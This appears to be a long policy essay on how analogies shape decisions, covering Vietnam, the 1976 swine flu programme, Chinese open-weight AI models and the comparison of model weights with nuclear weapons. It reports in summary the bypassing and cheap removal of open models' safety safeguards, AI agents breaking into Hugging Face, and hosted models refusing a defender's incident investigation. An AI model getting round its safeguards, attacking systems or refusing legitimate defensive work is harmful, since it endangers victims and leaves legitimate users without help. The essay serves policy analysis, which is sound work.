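Many of Johnson's advisers drew more specific guidance from the Korean War. North Korea invaded the South in 1950, and an American-led force drove the invaders back. When that force advanced towards the Chinese border, China sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers and turned a near victory into a long stalemate. These advisers concluded that American troops could save the southern half of a divided country as long as they did not provoke China.

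George Ball, the under secretary of state, expected the United States to fail in Vietnam as France had. The surrender of a French garrison to Vietnamese communist forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 had led France to give up Indochina. In a memorandum of October 1964, Ball also listed ways Vietnam differed from Korea. In Korea, the United States had a United Nations mandate and the support of more than fifty countries. South Korea had a stable government and people who were ready to fight, and the enemy had openly marched across the border. South Vietnam had had a series of weak governments, its people were exhausted by twenty years of war, and the enemy was infiltrating slowly.

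Ball criticized the Korean analogy as Bartha recommends, by identifying what had made intervention work in Korea and showing that much of it was missing in Vietnam. His argument did not change the policy. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent Johnson a memorandum that rejected the French comparison, arguing that France had been a colonial power with a divided public at home. Khong attributes the officials' persistence to people's tendency to fit new information into what they already believe. Bundy and his colleagues looked hard for differences between themselves and the French, but gave much less weight to the differences between Vietnam and Korea.

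Khong holds that analogies helped officials with six tasks: defining the situation, judging the stakes, finding a possible response, and estimating whether that response would succeed, whether it was morally right and what could go wrong. When officials compared the conflict to Korea, it looked like an invasion from outside rather than a civil war, and American credibility seemed to be at stake throughout Asia. Sending troops seemed both right and likely to work, with China as the main danger.

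### Cause or justification?

Leaders have reason to cite history in public whether or not it influenced them, because it can help them win support. Johnson cited Munich when he announced the troop increase in Vietnam on 28 July 1965. A sceptic could argue that he had already decided to fight for other reasons, such as containing communism or fear of looking weak, and then chose the example most likely to persuade the public.

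Khong's first answer is that officials also used these analogies in private. They repeatedly mentioned Korea in secret memoranda and in meetings that they didn't expect voters to read about. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that officials used the analogies only to persuade the public. But an adviser who already wanted war would have had as much reason to mention Korea in a secret memorandum, to persuade colleagues, as in a speech.

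Khong's other answer concerns the details of what Johnson chose. In July 1965 the options included withdrawing, keeping the force at roughly 75,000, increasing it gradually, and calling up the reserves while bombing the North much harder. Containment and Munich both explain why Johnson did not withdraw, but not why he rejected the harshest measures, which promised a quicker result. He raised the force to 125,000, with more to follow, and kept tight limits on the bombing. Khong argues that officials who remembered China's intervention in Korea would choose just this combination. If the analogies had been only rhetoric, there would be no reason for the policy to match one of them so closely.

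This is a good test because the sceptic's explanation predicts something different, but it is not decisive. Johnson had another reason for caution, since he was trying to get a large programme of domestic reforms through Congress and mobilising the reserves would have put it at risk. He could also have feared China without thinking of 1950, because it bordered North Vietnam and had recently tested an atomic bomb. Khong has stronger evidence about how the administration fought than about why it went to war.

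### Swine flu in 1976

Early in 1976 a new strain of influenza infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Tests linked it to the virus that scientists held responsible for the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 50 million people. On 13 March David Sencer, the head of the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. He also had in mind the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, when most of the vaccine had arrived too late. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress provided $135 million.

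The comparison with 1918 depended on the virus being able to spread among people outside a crowded barracks, and nobody then knew whether it could. By the summer there was evidence that it did not. Doctors had found no outbreak elsewhere in the United States, and the southern hemisphere's winter was passing without one. Some scientists, including Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease appeared. The government went ahead with mass vaccination anyway, and took on the legal liability when insurers refused to cover the manufacturers.

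Vaccination began on 1 October, but the pandemic never arrived. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases.

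The outcome alone doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. If the chance of another 1918 had been even a few per cent, preparing for it would have been reasonable, but that did not require injecting everyone. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding in March both to order the vaccine and to use it. Officials could have left the second decision until the autumn, and they had set no point at which new evidence would make them reconsider. Neustadt and Fineberg also found that the people involved had their own agendas, including showing what preventive medicine could do. As with Vietnam, the analogy was one influence among several. It mattered because it gave officials a vivid picture of the worst case, and they found it hard to argue for waiting.

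### How metaphors enter technology policy

Comparisons for a new technology can have an effect long before a president has to make a decision. *AI is Like…*, a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas for the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes five stages at which this can happen.

The earliest stage is innovation itself. In the 2000s, engineers who thought of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" may have been more willing to keep working on it after General Motors cancelled its own model. At the second stage, metaphors influence who studies a technology's effects. For instance, comparing software code to legal text encouraged lawyers to study software. At the third stage, a description can help put an issue on the political agenda or keep it off. Campaigners against landmines and blinding lasers succeeded partly by dwelling on gruesome injuries, an approach that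 has worked less well against autonomous weapons.

The fourth stage is policymaking. An official who thinks of AI as a product will turn to product safety law, which may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a model. In the last stage, legislatures and courts often extend existing rules by analogy. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the software a sophisticated collage tool that stored compressed copies of their work. Defenders of the software compared it to an inspector who measures paintings without copying them. The collage comparison favours a ruling of copyright infringement, while the inspector comparison favours a ruling that training is lawful.

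Maas's example from internet law is the word "cyberspace". For more than a decade the American military treated the internet as another domain of conflict, alongside land, sea, air and outer space. Because armed forces organise themselves by domain, this view made it natural to give the military a larger role in cybersecurity and to create a separate Cyber Command. It also influenced how lawyers applied the laws of war to hacking. Another popular metaphor of the time, "information superhighway", instead suggested a public utility for commerce that the federal government would pay for and regulate.

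The sceptic's objection to Khong also applies here. Generals who wanted a larger role had good reason to prefer a word that implied one, and hostile states were attacking American networks whatever word people used. Maas's stages identify where a metaphor could influence decisions, but showing that it did requires evidence of what officials would have done without it. The review itself cites the 2011 crime experiment as a reason for caution, because most people preferred enforcement even after reading a description of crime as a virus.

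Many comparisons are available at each stage. Maas lists 55 for AI, and Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, sorts the metaphors of political debate into 49 types so that researchers can compare their results. Neither tests what effect the metaphors have. Maas does not think policymakers can or should avoid analogies, but warns that relying on one tends to hide the others. A comparison can also be hard to replace once a law depends on it.

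### Chinese models and Huawei equipment

A current example is the claim that Chinese open-weight models are the new Huawei equipment. Two House committees made this comparison in November 2026. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, noted in September that seven senators had already cited the removal of Huawei equipment from American networks when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models. In the view of Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, the telecoms analogy is "already writing U.S. policy". Sharma also pointed to the annual defence bill of December 2025, which ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

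The senators' appeal shows that politicians now use the comparison to argue for action. The defence bill is weaker evidence. Khong's critics would say that Congress could have wanted DeepSeek off military computers because it feared for the security of data, without thinking of Huawei. The bill's short deadline for removing software from government systems also looks more like the treatment of the Chinese-owned video app TikTok than like the Huawei programme, which has taken years. In 2023 the White House gave federal agencies 30 days to remove TikTok from their devices.

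The comparison appeals to officials partly because the Huawei episode was so expensive. Chinese state banks lent Huawei's customers money to buy its equipment, at prices that a Samsung executive told British lawmakers no profit-seeking company could match. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from American networks, and had to add about $3 billion as the approved costs rose. The work was unfinished six years after the programme began. Officials who expect Chinese models to follow the same course will want to act before American businesses depend on them.

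Weights differ from telecoms equipment in ways that weaken this argument. The developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy, and the government cannot remove every copy from the country as it can a radio mast. Changing supplier is also much easier. Sharma reports that adapting a Chinese model to run on American chips takes days rather than years, and that developers in Southeast Asia have built on both Chinese and American models to avoid depending on either.

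Sharma still thinks the comparison holds for the business around the weights. A country that adopts a free model also needs chips, data centres, trained engineers and, before long, a newer model. Chinese companies are offering these together. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. When DeepSeek released its latest model in 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day.

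Ethiopia had a similar experience with telecoms. In 2006 it accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese credit to build a national network with equipment from ZTE, another Chinese supplier. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but the country came to depend on ZTE. It eventually had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

The policy that the Huawei comparison supports depends on why Huawei was a problem. American officials feared that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on networks or shut them down, and the remedy for that was to remove the equipment. Sharma writes that no one has publicly confirmed a case of China using a Huawei backdoor for espionage, and that the real source of power was being the supplier customers had to return to. If so, banning downloads would achieve little, because the countries most likely to become dependent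 are outside American jurisdiction. Sharma proposes that the United States instead offer those countries good open models of its own, along with affordable computing power and finance.

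## What is known about open-weight models themselves?

Some of the seven features are easy to establish for open-weight models because they follow from how computers store and copy files. Others depend on tests that companies and governments began running only recently, and most of those tests cover hacking. The best-studied models are GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, published in June and August 2026.

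### Copies, recall and visibility

Published weights are easy to copy. On a one-gigabit internet connection, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download, and a small model of 4 gigabytes takes about half a minute. Anyone who has the files can pass them on. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept sharing them.

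A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses control over them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noted this in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Nobody needs an experiment to confirm it, and neither side of the debate disputes it.

A developer that wants to choose who uses a model therefore has to do so before publication. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. It offered early access to selected partners and reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. According to Baptista and Chen, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai published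 the weights on 25 August, eleven days after the announcement and three days ahead of its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

Private use is also hard to see. In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The company's investigators had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, but they wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that they did not know which model had driven the attack, or whether it was hosted or open. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were responsible (Fortune, 2026). This is only one case, but few victims will have better records.

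### How long safeguards last

An attacker may not need to change an open model to misuse it. In tests for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated trials, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The same techniques never worked against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic sells those models, so it benefits from the comparison, but an outside test also found GLM-5.3 easy to misuse. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of the thirteen attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, a company that measures the hacking ability of AI models.

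Safeguards also barely hindered AISI's tests of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a more mixed verdict in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), but it too found that the model would help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software.

Open-weight models can be retrained so that they never refuse. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites a cost of about $1,200 for removing GLM-5.3's safeguards, less than the House committees gave for one recent Chinese model. AISI's researchers also think that anyone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

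There is strong evidence that the safeguards on current open models do not stop a determined user from getting help with hacking. The evidence on whether a developer could build lasting safeguards is weaker. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with biological material on models of about 7 billion weights. The filtered models withstood far more retraining than models that had only learned to refuse, though they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. Filtering works less well for preventing help with hacking, because a model needs much the same knowledge to write good software.

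### Hardware, running costs and lawful uses

A computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. The amount needed is easy to estimate:

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often compress each weight to about 4 bits, with some loss of quality. Kimi K3's download, for instance, comes to roughly 4.5 bits per weight. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. The estimates below leave out the extra memory a model needs for the text it is processing.

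| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Machine that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small open model | 8 billion | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB | One data-centre chip |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | Several data-centre chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Server with eight of the largest chips |

Enthusiasts run these models on less hardware. A reader who commented on Hugging Face's disclosure wrote that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers. This is plausible, since four of them have 512 gigabytes of memory in total.

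Most people who want to use a large model can rent hardware or pay a hosting company instead of buying a machine. AISI estimated the price of a long simulated attack in which a model processed 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The attack cost about $85 with either of two hosted Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand such attempts would cost $46,000 with GLM-5.2, which a criminal gang could afford. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. These are advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

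The need for computing power limits who can own a machine for the largest models much more than who can use those models, because people can rent machines. Renting leaves a record, since the machine's owner bills the customer, but a company that rents out bare machines doesn't normally see what its customers run on them.

Low prices attract honest customers too. According to AISI, organisations can also keep their data in-house and adapt a model to their own work, and no provider can change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Vonk, who found GLM-5.3 alarming, usually recommends running models at home for these reasons. Licences seldom prevent such uses. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a talk to students at Harvard, describes GLM-5.3's licence as close to the permissive MIT licence, except that companies above $10 billion must pass a security review.

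Open-weight models clearly have a variety of lawful uses, but the total value of those uses is not well established. A monetary estimate would also leave out some of what supporters care about. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

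### The lag behind hosted models

Testers measure how far open models trail hosted ones by finding the earliest hosted model that performed about as well and counting the months between the two releases. In July 2026, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for hacking. In earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

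AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 separate tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst could manage to problems for a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best hosted models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. AISI also had it attack simulated networks from start to finish. An attack on one of these, a company network with about 20 computers, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5.

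| Open model | Ability tested | Similar hosted model | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a whole network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |

CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, so two governments' testers agree on the four-month figure. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The seven-month end of AISI's range applies only to the better of the two open models. The other, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse in the attack on the company network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best hosted model even when it was new. For AI abilities in general,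 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

When hosted models are improving fast, open models that lag by only a few months can be much less capable. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. In July, American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 tasks from ExploitBench, a test that awards credit for each stage of building an exploit. CAISI reported that the model scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2, but never reached the last and most dangerous stage, running any code the attacker chooses on the target. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best hosted models, with their safeguards off, reached that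 stage on an average of 20 tasks.

GLM-5.3 reached that stage a month later. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and about four and a half months later Z.ai published a model with similar results on one kind of hacking. Z.ai's own figures suggest that newer hosted models were still well ahead at attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws and 54.4% at exploiting them, while an American rival scored 83.8% and 78.0%, as Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

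All these estimates are based on release dates. A laboratory may have used a model internally for months before releasing it, so open models probably trail the best existing models by more than they trail the best released ones. The released models matter more to someone deciding whether to publish weights, because users could turn to those instead.

### How much risk do open models add?

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes tests OpenAI ran before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, assuming that a determined attacker would do the same. It still performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the level the company classed as high risk. In biology, the retrained model was slightly better than existing open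 models but did not substantially advance what they could do. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish.

The study has the right design for estimating marginal risk, since it compares the worst version of a new model with what people can already get. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result applies to a model a year older than GLM-5.3. The study also measured what the model could do in tests, not the harm people would do with it.

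The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes open models as useful, especially to people with few resources, but harder to protect from misuse. According to the report, it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That finding concerns models in general, but such safeguards offer much less protection once the weights are public.

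Anthropic's report of September 2026 made the most serious claim so far about one open model. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking abilities available to criminals and hostile states, while also acknowledging that defenders could use it. They compared it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders because of its skill at hacking. Vonk gives the main results:

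| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full takeover of an open-source program's execution, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The scores in the first test, 12.2% and 13.7%, are close enough that the difference could be chance. In the second test, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero, and Anthropic took the rise from 0% to 4% as a sign that open models had crossed a threshold. An Anthropic researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

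Outsiders have also tested GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated its ability to develop exploits at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of the thirteen attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code, which can reveal what someone has altered. Hosted models do this too. Such recall casts doubt on some tests of finding flaws, but much less on the three completed attacks.

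These tests are good evidence that GLM-5.3 can do things that earlier open models could not, but they do not measure how many crimes its release has caused. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in early October that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after publication. Lambert also argued that even a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a disaster, and that people who had predicted unprecedented harm from current open models were "set up to be wrong".

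A rush of disclosures of severe flaws in widely used software followed, which some called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive repairs. Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox, but a criminal with such a page would still have to get people to visit it.

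Lambert is right about the remaining steps, but the steps of an attack are not equally hard. Criminals have long known how to lure people to a web page, while building a new browser exploit used to take rare skill. If GLM-5.3 supplies that skill cheaply, the steps that remain are ones criminals can already do. A first month without reported attacks is also weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to prepare and victims can seldom identify the model behind an attack. Black October is just as hard to interpret, because a disclosure often means that a defender has found a flaw and started to fix it, and hosted models can find flaws too.

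Evidence on other weapons is more limited. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes simulated tests of intelligence work and weapons development in which open models performed between the company's Sonnet and Mythos-class models. It says the open models were "often still capable of concerning levels". AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, and the same caution applies to biology.

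### Open models and defence

Supporters of open models often cite the Hugging Face break-in, saying the company had to use an open model to investigate because hosted models refused. Hugging Face's own account largely confirms this. Its staff first sent the attack logs, which contained real attack commands, to leading hosted models. The providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

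In a later report, which Fortune quoted, Hugging Face named the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and wrote that they had "refused a large part of that work", so the refusal was not total. Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept the attackers' data and the passwords and keys in the logs inside the company, which no change to the hosted models' filters could have done. OpenAI's models had carried out the attack, so an open model helped to repair damage done by closed ones.

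Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it concluded only that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an emergency, and it added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers could keep those measures and relax the filters for investigators they have verified in advance. The case is good evidence that an open model can help a defender whose requests hosted models have refused, but one incident can't show how often this happens or whether such help outweighs what attackers gain.

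Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview shows that defenders can also benefit without open weights. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. They had about four and a half months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The protection from that head start depends on how many flaws software makers had fixed by then and how many customers had installed the fixes.

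## Are model weights like nuclear weapons?

GLM-5.3 is good at breaking into computers, but nobody has shown that it could help destroy a city. People who compare open weights to nuclear weapons are mostly thinking of later models, one of which they expect to let small groups kill very large numbers of people. They look to nuclear history because governments have kept nuclear weapons from all but a few states since 1945.

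### Hinton, Lessig and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio. In late 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked on X whether open-source development could have stopped Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Hinton replied, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," according to Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*. He added that the good guys would always have bigger ones, so all should be well. LeCun answered that AI "is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities".

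Hinton returned to the comparison at a conference in Toronto in February 2024. He said that publishing large models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", a chain of electronics shops. *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reported that he no longer thought anyone could slow AI down, because the economic incentives were too strong. Instead, he wanted regulators to stop companies from opening up large models.

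Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, described open-weight AI as "a bomb that you're making available for free", with no sure way to defuse it, in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. He is an unlikely critic of openness, since he founded Creative Commons and sat on the board of the Free Software Foundation. He called it "obviously fallacious" to argue for open weights from the success of open-source software, because nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb.

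These remarks refute, by counterexample, the general claim that anything becomes safer when everyone has it, but they don't show that AI models are among the exceptions. A supporter of open models can agree about bombs and still believe models are more like software.

Lessig's view was also milder than the comparison to a free bomb suggests. He thought current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and that developing countries would get access to AI only through open models. A bomb worried him because nobody could disarm it once it was out. If chips had kill switches and users could not remove a model's safeguards, he said, "then maybe you wouldn't worry".

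Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar argument in November 2026, though about weapons in general. He warned that within a year, releasing open-weight models could be as dangerous as giving weapons to billions of people, because users could remove the safeguards and use the models to make biological weapons. He proposed building a lock into every chip, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

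Hinton has also made a more careful version of the argument in interviews. He points out that most would-be nuclear powers are held back by the difficulty of getting fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In AI, training a large model is the expensive step, and adapting a trained one to a new purpose is cheap. A company that publishes its weights therefore gives away the part that a terrorist group or a small criminal gang could never have produced. This argument is stronger than the Radio Shack remark because Hinton specifies what nuclear weapons and model weights are supposed to have in common.

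LeCun has kept to his original reply that AI "is not a bomb; it is not meant to kill people" (AsianFin, *Meta AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence is Not a Nuclear Bomb*). Taken literally, this is a weak objection, because a model's danger depends on what people can do with it, not on what its makers intended. People have used airliners as weapons, though nobody designed them for that. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, made the point better in ITPro Today's *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*. She argued that nuclear weapons are one application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications. A fair comparison would be between AI and nuclear technology as a whole, including power stations and cancer treatment.

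### Bomb, material or design?

A nuclear weapon is a finished object made from a scarce material according to a design. People who compare model weights to nuclear weapons may have the object, the material or the design in mind, and each comparison leads to different policies.

If weights are like a finished bomb, whoever has them can already do the harm. No state lets its citizens own a nuclear bomb, however good their reasons, so this comparison supports a complete ban on publication. Governments don't let companies keep nuclear bombs and rent them out either, so a consistent policy would also take the most capable models away from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which most people who use the comparison would not accept.

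An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks the heads of AI companies are in a somewhat similar position when they decide to release a model that could eventually harm millions. A released model, however, does harm only when other people misuse it. Gibbons also quotes two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a widely usable technology that others can improve.

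If weights are like fissile material, governments should guard them but let people benefit from them. The United States has nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). Partner countries receive reactor fuel for their power stations but agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Hosted models work in much the same way, since customers get the answers but not the weights. The comparison therefore favours hosted access over publishing the weights.

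If weights are like a bomb's design, they are information, and they do no harm until someone combines them with something physical. Critics likewise called the published genome of the 1918 influenza virus the design of a weapon. A government could classify such a design, or it could assume that the design will get out and guard the physical ingredients. Those ingredients depend on the threat. Making a biological weapon requires a laboratory, samples and practical skill, while breaking into a company's network requires little more than a computer and an internet connection.

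### Testing the comparisons

The seven features separate these comparisons quite clearly. The table leaves out the finished bomb, which has much the same features as the material inside it but no peaceful use.

| Feature | Fissile material | A bomb design | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Governments can recover it and dilute it | Nobody can recall it | Nobody can recall them |
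| Cost of copying | Every batch needs a large plant | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Scarce inputs | It is the scarce input | Useless without the material | Computing power, which people can rent; for some harms, a laboratory too |
| Available substitutes | None for a nuclear explosive | Much public knowledge | Hosted models and other open models |
| Offence–defence balance | Hardly any defence, so states rely on deterrence | The same | Disputed, and different for each threat |
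| Breadth of legitimate use | Power, research and ship engines | Very narrow | Very wide |
| Visibility | Radiation and large plants | Hard to see | Hard to see |

Hinton's comparison with fissile material is right in one important respect. Publishing a model's weights removes a large cost barrier at once, and few other decisions could remove one as large. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, an invented figure, and $1,200 to retrain to ignore its safeguards, as Vonk reported for GLM-5.3. Once the weights are published, a newcomer can have a model that ignores its safeguards for about one eighty-thousandth of the original training cost.

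But after that, weights differ from uranium because they can be copied. A country that gives away enough uranium for one bomb has that much less, and the recipient can make only one bomb, whereas someone who passes on a model still has it. More uranium also always means more possible bombs, but publishing another model saves a newcomer nothing if one of equal ability is already public. Hinton's argument is therefore strongest for the first open model to reach a dangerous level of ability, and much weaker for the models that follow it, because their marginal risk is measured against a baseline that already includes the first.

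Governments have also reversed nuclear dangers in ways that have no equivalent for model files. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted about 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium into fuel for American power stations. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them.

Elizabeth Seger, who has written on when to publish powerful models, thinks people overstate how irreversible a release is. In Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, she argued that if websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub removed a model, most people would find it very hard to obtain. This is a good point about people who want to make fake nude images or harass a politician, but it matters much less for the dangers behind the nuclear comparison, which come from a few highly motivated people. Seger made the same exception for extreme risks such as new pathogens.

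Fissile material is also easier to find than model weights. Klyman and Piliero note that other countries can detect large movements of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across a border. Inspectors can measure the radiation that uranium and plutonium give off. A private copy of a model gives off no such signal, and a hard disk that holds one looks like any other.

Officials can also partly distinguish peaceful from military nuclear work. Klyman and Piliero overstate the distinction when they describe enriching uranium to bomb grade and separating plutonium from spent fuel as steps with no peaceful purpose, since France separates plutonium to make new fuel for its power stations. Still, an inspector who finds either activity has a reason to ask questions. Models have no such warning sign, because the system that helps a chemist find a drug may also help someone else find a poison.

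Control of nuclear material works because plants are few and large, the material cannot multiply, and instruments can detect it. In Bartha's terms, these are critical factors, and published weights are known to lack them. The analogy therefore fails as an argument for accounting for every copy of a published model, as inspectors account for uranium. Unpublished weights are more like nuclear material, because a handful of companies hold the most capable ones and each knows where its copies are supposed to be. The comparison supports guarding those copies well and thinking hard before the first release.

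Proposals for locks run into the same difficulty. American nuclear weapons have permissive action links, coded locks that keep anyone without authority from setting off the weapon, and Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for an equivalent for AI. But a lock inside a set of weights protects nothing once one person has removed it and shared the result, whereas a thief who cannot open the lock on a bomb has to build another bomb. Russell and Lessig would avoid this problem by putting the lock in the chip. However, the chips already in use don't have one, small models run on ordinary laptops, and a chip would need some way to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

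### How nuclear secrecy fared

The United States has tried to control both nuclear knowledge and nuclear material, with different results. Attempts to control knowledge came first. Before the Second World War, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, urged colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. One work that Hatz reviewed found that his effort had limited or ambiguous success, though it probably made physicists more aware of what their research could lead to and helped prepare the way for later censorship.

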